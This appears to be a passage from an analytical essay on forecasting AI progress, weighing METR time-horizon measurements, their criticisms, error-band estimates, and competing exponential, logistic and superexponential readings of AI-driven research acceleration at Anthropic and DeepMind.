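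Better evidence of a change comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators used unreleased models as well as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new slope on METR's graph at 29 points a year. That gives about 31 points over 13 months, compared with 15 at a rate of 14 a year. But dprkay found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matches the graph quite well. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

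The index's linear rise and the time horizon's exponential rise are more consistent than they appear. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from METR's data without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. On METR's tasks, difficulty for an AI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so steady gains in ability become exponential growth when expressed in hours.

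### Objections to the measurements

Critics most often point to the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train its models on those topics, even by accident. The 2026 revision added long tasks, but people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 longest.

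In a reply published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, argues that the growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon, and that errors in timing barely affect the rate because the tasks cover a 10,000-fold range of lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, supports this. It included the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were much less robust. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

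However, Kwa accepts a colleague's point, made by Tom Cunningham, that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. Forecasters care most about that part of the trend.

METR acknowledges that its error bars are wide. Its first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because they all attempt the same tasks.

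The tasks also cover little besides software. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Kwa estimates that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. In some fields the method doesn't work, because the time a person needs is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding and a broad range of paid work as examples.

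Automatic grading is a more serious problem for forecasting. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark. METR has also found that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Kwa suggests the gap will last because companies can turn any task with an automatic grader into a reinforcement learning exercise, so models train on the same kind of work that benchmarks contain.

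Naam compared benchmark estimates of time horizons with data from inside two companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 80 percent success, the horizons on real work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than the benchmark estimates for the same models. The central estimates for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam obtained the benchmark estimates by converting scores on the Epoch index into hours, which adds a source of error, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

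Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, though this covers only four months at one company. If the pattern holds, the benchmark trend will overstate how fast AI is becoming useful as well as how useful it is now. If benchmarks instead overstated real-work horizons by a constant factor, the doubling time would be unchanged.

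Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Their alternative method, which allows for this difference, better predicted success on tasks not used to fit it. They see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty should stay regular for longer tasks. Lewis (2026) goes further, arguing in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so nobody can safely say whether progress is exponential.

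The method may not suit very long tasks. Cotra points out that one person can debug a failing test faster than a team can, but several people can divide up a month-long project. A model that reliably handles two-week tasks might therefore manage much larger projects, in which case a horizon in hours would no longer measure difficulty.

### How far ahead the record supports a forecast

Farmer and Lafond's error formula, which they built for product costs, can also be applied to this series. Its inputs are the length of the record and the yearly volatility, K. Each model below had a longer horizon than the one before it.

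| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Growth since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 1.4-fold in 14 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 12-fold in 9 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 2-fold in 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.8-fold in 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 1.5-fold in 4 months |
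| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 2.3-fold in 2 months |

Comparing each step with the average growth rate, adjusted for the different gaps between releases, gives a K of about 0.8 for the steps since February 2025 and 1.15 for the whole table, against 0.15 for solar modules. Relative to its yearly rate of improvement, the AI series is no more erratic than a typical product. Its K is between a third and two-thirds of that rate, while K for Farmer and Lafond's products was about three-quarters of theirs.

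The table below gives the typical error factors, which should cover about two-thirds of outcomes.

| Time ahead | Using steps since February 2025 | Using steps since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 years | 7.2 | 8.2 |

These figures are rough because they come from four steps in one case and six in the other. Measurement noise inflates K, especially over gaps of two months, but the simple formula understated the errors for product costs.

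Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours at the growth rate since February 2025 gives 95 hours for late November, with a two-thirds range of 37 to 250. The growth rate over the whole table gives 51 hours, with a range of 16 to 160. The work week reported in November falls within both ranges, near the bottom of the first.

The record therefore supports a forecast about one year ahead, to within a factor of three or four. Because growth is so fast, an error of that size means reaching a given horizon only five to nine months early or late, provided the growth rate holds. Two years ahead, the forecast is too vague to plan around. The steps since February 2025 give a central forecast of about 2,300 hours for February 2028, with a two-thirds range from two months to eight years of one person's work. Even the bottom of that range is ten times longer than any task used to fit the trend, since the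 longest tasks behind METR's 2026 figures took people about 30 hours.

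## Whether the AI trend will hold, speed up or bend

Farmer and Lafond's error formula assumes that a technology's average rate of improvement stays the same. Forecasters disagree about whether this is true of AI. From the same measurements, some expect the time horizon to keep doubling at a steady pace, some expect each doubling to take less time than the last, and some think growth is already levelling off.

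### Three curves through the same points

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, fitted a steady exponential to only 12 leading models. The exponential needs two constants, and it accounted for at least 96 percent of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. METR thought a curve with more constants would probably overfit, but it did not claim to have ruled out other shapes. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, and the start of a logistic curve looks almost the same as an exponential. METR therefore called it "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether the horizon would level off. The steady growth is not an artifact of the method, because METR does not use release dates when it estimates a model's horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

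The AI Futures Project and others think the growth may be superexponential, for two reasons. First, the horizon is measured in hours, and later doublings may require less new skill than earlier ones, since someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon without anything physical becoming infinite. Second, AI may speed up AI research, in which case AI itself would improve faster, not only its score in hours.

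Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by comparing how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, predicted four measures of AI ability: the logarithm of METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early models, scored it mainly on models released in the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

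Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, all but WeirdML. On those three, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For METR's horizons, this means one steady exponential replaced another. Several smoothly accelerating curves forecast about as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test could not show whether a logistic curve would have forecast better.

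*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues that the horizon is following a logistic curve, or S-curve. Its three authors, at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted one to 15 leading models up to November 2025 and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted its logarithm. Measured their way, a 20 percent error on a three-hour horizon counts far more than a 20 percent error on a two-second one, so the newest few models largely determined the fit. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair.

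The S-curve failed in the month the paper appeared, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. The curve's ceiling is twice its midpoint value. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed midpoint with a horizon of 2.3 hours, so the ceiling can't have been much above 4.5 hours. METR's revised tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, and the same adjustment would lift the ceiling to about seven hours.

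The paper's more elaborate model multiplies two S-curves, one for ability gained from pretraining and one for reasoning, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattened. METR's original trend, in which task length doubled every seven months, reached about five hours in July, and by November models were finishing week-long tasks.

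The idea behind the model can survive these failures, because a new breakthrough would add another S-curve. The paper mainly aims to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it leaves other researchers to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely. Kurzweil's theory of successive paradigms has the same gap. The model does have one consequence that can be checked against data. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve always falls, so the percentage growth rate of a product of several such curves also falls unless something new is added. METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2019, so if the model is right, new sources of progress must have been arriving faster than the old ones ran out.

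### How quickly the forecasts separate

The table projects each reading forward from a horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR's 2026 tasks could measure. The logistic curve is at its midpoint now and had an early doubling time of four months. On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Reading | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
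|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 24 hours | 28 | 32 | 32 |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 29 | 53 | 172 | 565 |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 45 | 128 | 1,024 | About 8,200 |
| Superexponential | 47 | 167 | About 6,600 | About 60 million |

In working time, the forecasts for three years ahead are four days, about three and a half months, four years and 30,000 years. The last comes from the superexponential curve, which by then is only four months from becoming infinite. Its doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, each 10% shorter than the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. The curve is hyperbolic, with a B of about 0.15.

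The date when the curve reaches infinity depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. At 5 percent, the curve would reach infinity in 80 months, and at 20 percent, in 20 months. A forecaster has to estimate this percentage from a handful of noisy doublings. The two fastest curves differ by only 3 percent after six months and 30 percent after a year, much less than METR's margin of error for a single model.

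### How automated research could speed itself up

The main argument for acceleration is that AI is starting to do AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that in some economic models, automation could compress many years of progress into months. Whether that happens depends on how much progress extra research produces.

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a lab can do with a given set of chips, and let E be research effort. A common formula is

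growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. When people do the research, E grows only as fast as labs can hire. When AI does it, better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to λ − β.

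Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that doubling research effort eventually produces more than one doubling of software efficiency. If it produces exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it produces less, progress continues but slows.

Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip research needed about 18 times as many researchers after 25 doublings of density. That is about four doublings of research effort, so each one produced roughly six doublings of density. If denser chips had done the research themselves, with research effort growing in proportion to density, the chip industry would easily have met the condition for acceleration. Nobody has comparably long records for AI software.

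Limited compute makes the condition harder to meet, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally. Ten times as much labor with the same chips would then produce only about three times as much research, which in effect halves λ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, each doubling of S raises the growth rate by 23 percent without the compute limit but lowers it by 13 percent with it. The limit could be tighter still. If a third of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments that can't be shortened, even infinitely fast researchers could finish it only three times as fast.

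Cotra similarly estimates how much AI must already help researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. In Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, for a combined gain of 13.5-fold. Doubling that pace means a gain of about 182-fold a year, the square of 13.5. If compute still grows 4.5-fold, algorithms must improve about 40-fold a year, which is 3.4 times their old pace on a log scale. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which implies that algorithms contributed a somewhat larger share of progress to begin with.

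Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Labor is only half the input, so Cotra squares the range, which means labor must become about 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold, but such reports are weak evidence.

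### Evidence of a speed-up

The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's central estimate, based on Anthropic's internal capability index, that the company has been improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data for eleven weeks. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

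METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck holding progress back. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

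The size of the speed-up surprised some forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the earlier pace this year. But the estimate of the speed-up covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. Even if the estimate is right, a single doubling of the pace fits a faster exponential as well as a superexponential, which would require feedback to keep raising the pace.

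By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November.

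The interview is weaker evidence than the index, but the two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without extra research effort, and AI could be supplying enough of that effort to maintain the old pace. The difference between DeepMind and Anthropic may be real, or it may come from their different indexes.

Studies of individual developers measure a much smaller part of the process. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but afterward believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. A later METR study suggested that newer models do speed developers up, but the trial design no longer gave reliable measurements. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they did not want to do the work without AI. Others ran several AI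 agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured their output. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its data showed.

The mistaken impressions in the first trial are a reason to distrust staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's employee survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. Cotra's tenfold figure comes from a separate calculation, but the assumptions are loose enough that its agreement with the staff's twelvefold estimate may be partly luck.

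Revenue is another possible sign of acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total would have grown faster even if neither company's growth rate had risen. Hanson's growth modes produce acceleration in the same way, and this kind of acceleration ends once the fastest-growing part makes up most of the total.

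### Why the trend might bend

The faster growth since 2024 may depend on reinforcement learning compute, which can't keep growing as quickly. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, against threefold before 2024, and forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute spending. If reinforcement learning used 10 percent of a lab's training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew 4.5-fold, it would use all of that compute in just under three years, and could then grow only as fast as the total. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, still about tenfold growth a year.

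The gains may also be confined to work that a computer can grade. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics. In WeirdML, where progress stayed steady, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs have not trained models for these conditions. It also warns that a change in the pace of progress on WeirdML is hard to detect, because it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. If the recent pace depends on automatic grading, it could slow as labs run out of tasks that a program can check.

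Limits on money, chips and electricity would slow progress under any of the three readings. Companies could also choose to go slower, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do in September 2026. A curve can also flatten because a test has run out of hard questions. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are getting close to their maximum scores, which would hide further progress.

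### Observations that would favor each reading

A new record time horizon in 2027 will probably not settle whether the trend will hold, speed up or bend. Starting from the 40-hour horizon reported in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 130 hours a year later, and a four-month one gives 320. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 420 hours, too close to 320 for current measurements to separate. By November 2028 the constant four-month forecast is about 2,600 hours and the accelerating one about 16,600, but people may not be able to build tasks long enough to test either.

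The case for a steady exponential would be stronger if the doubling time stayed roughly constant through 2028 while labs handed more of their research to AI. It would also be stronger if METR repeated its Anthropic study and again found about twice the old pace, or if a capability index at DeepMind kept to its steady path while the share of code changes needing human help fell well below 88 percent. The DeepMind result would suggest that compute or harder ideas, rather than a shortage of programmers, limit progress.

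In a superexponential trend, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the example, it falls below three months by late 2027 and below two by late 2028. If feedback from AI research is the cause, Anthropic's pace should rise well beyond twice the old rate without faster growth in compute, and other labs should show a similar change. Revenue would add some support if the total grew more than tenfold per year once Anthropic accounted for most of it.

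Smaller percentage gains over several successive releases would support a logistic curve, provided the tests still had plenty of unsolved tasks. If the horizon is now at the midpoint of such a curve, it will not pass 80 hours. The flattening would be most convincing if training compute were still growing at its usual rate. If labs had cut back by agreement or run short of chips, forecasters would need to compare progress per unit of compute before concluding that the methods were reaching their limits.
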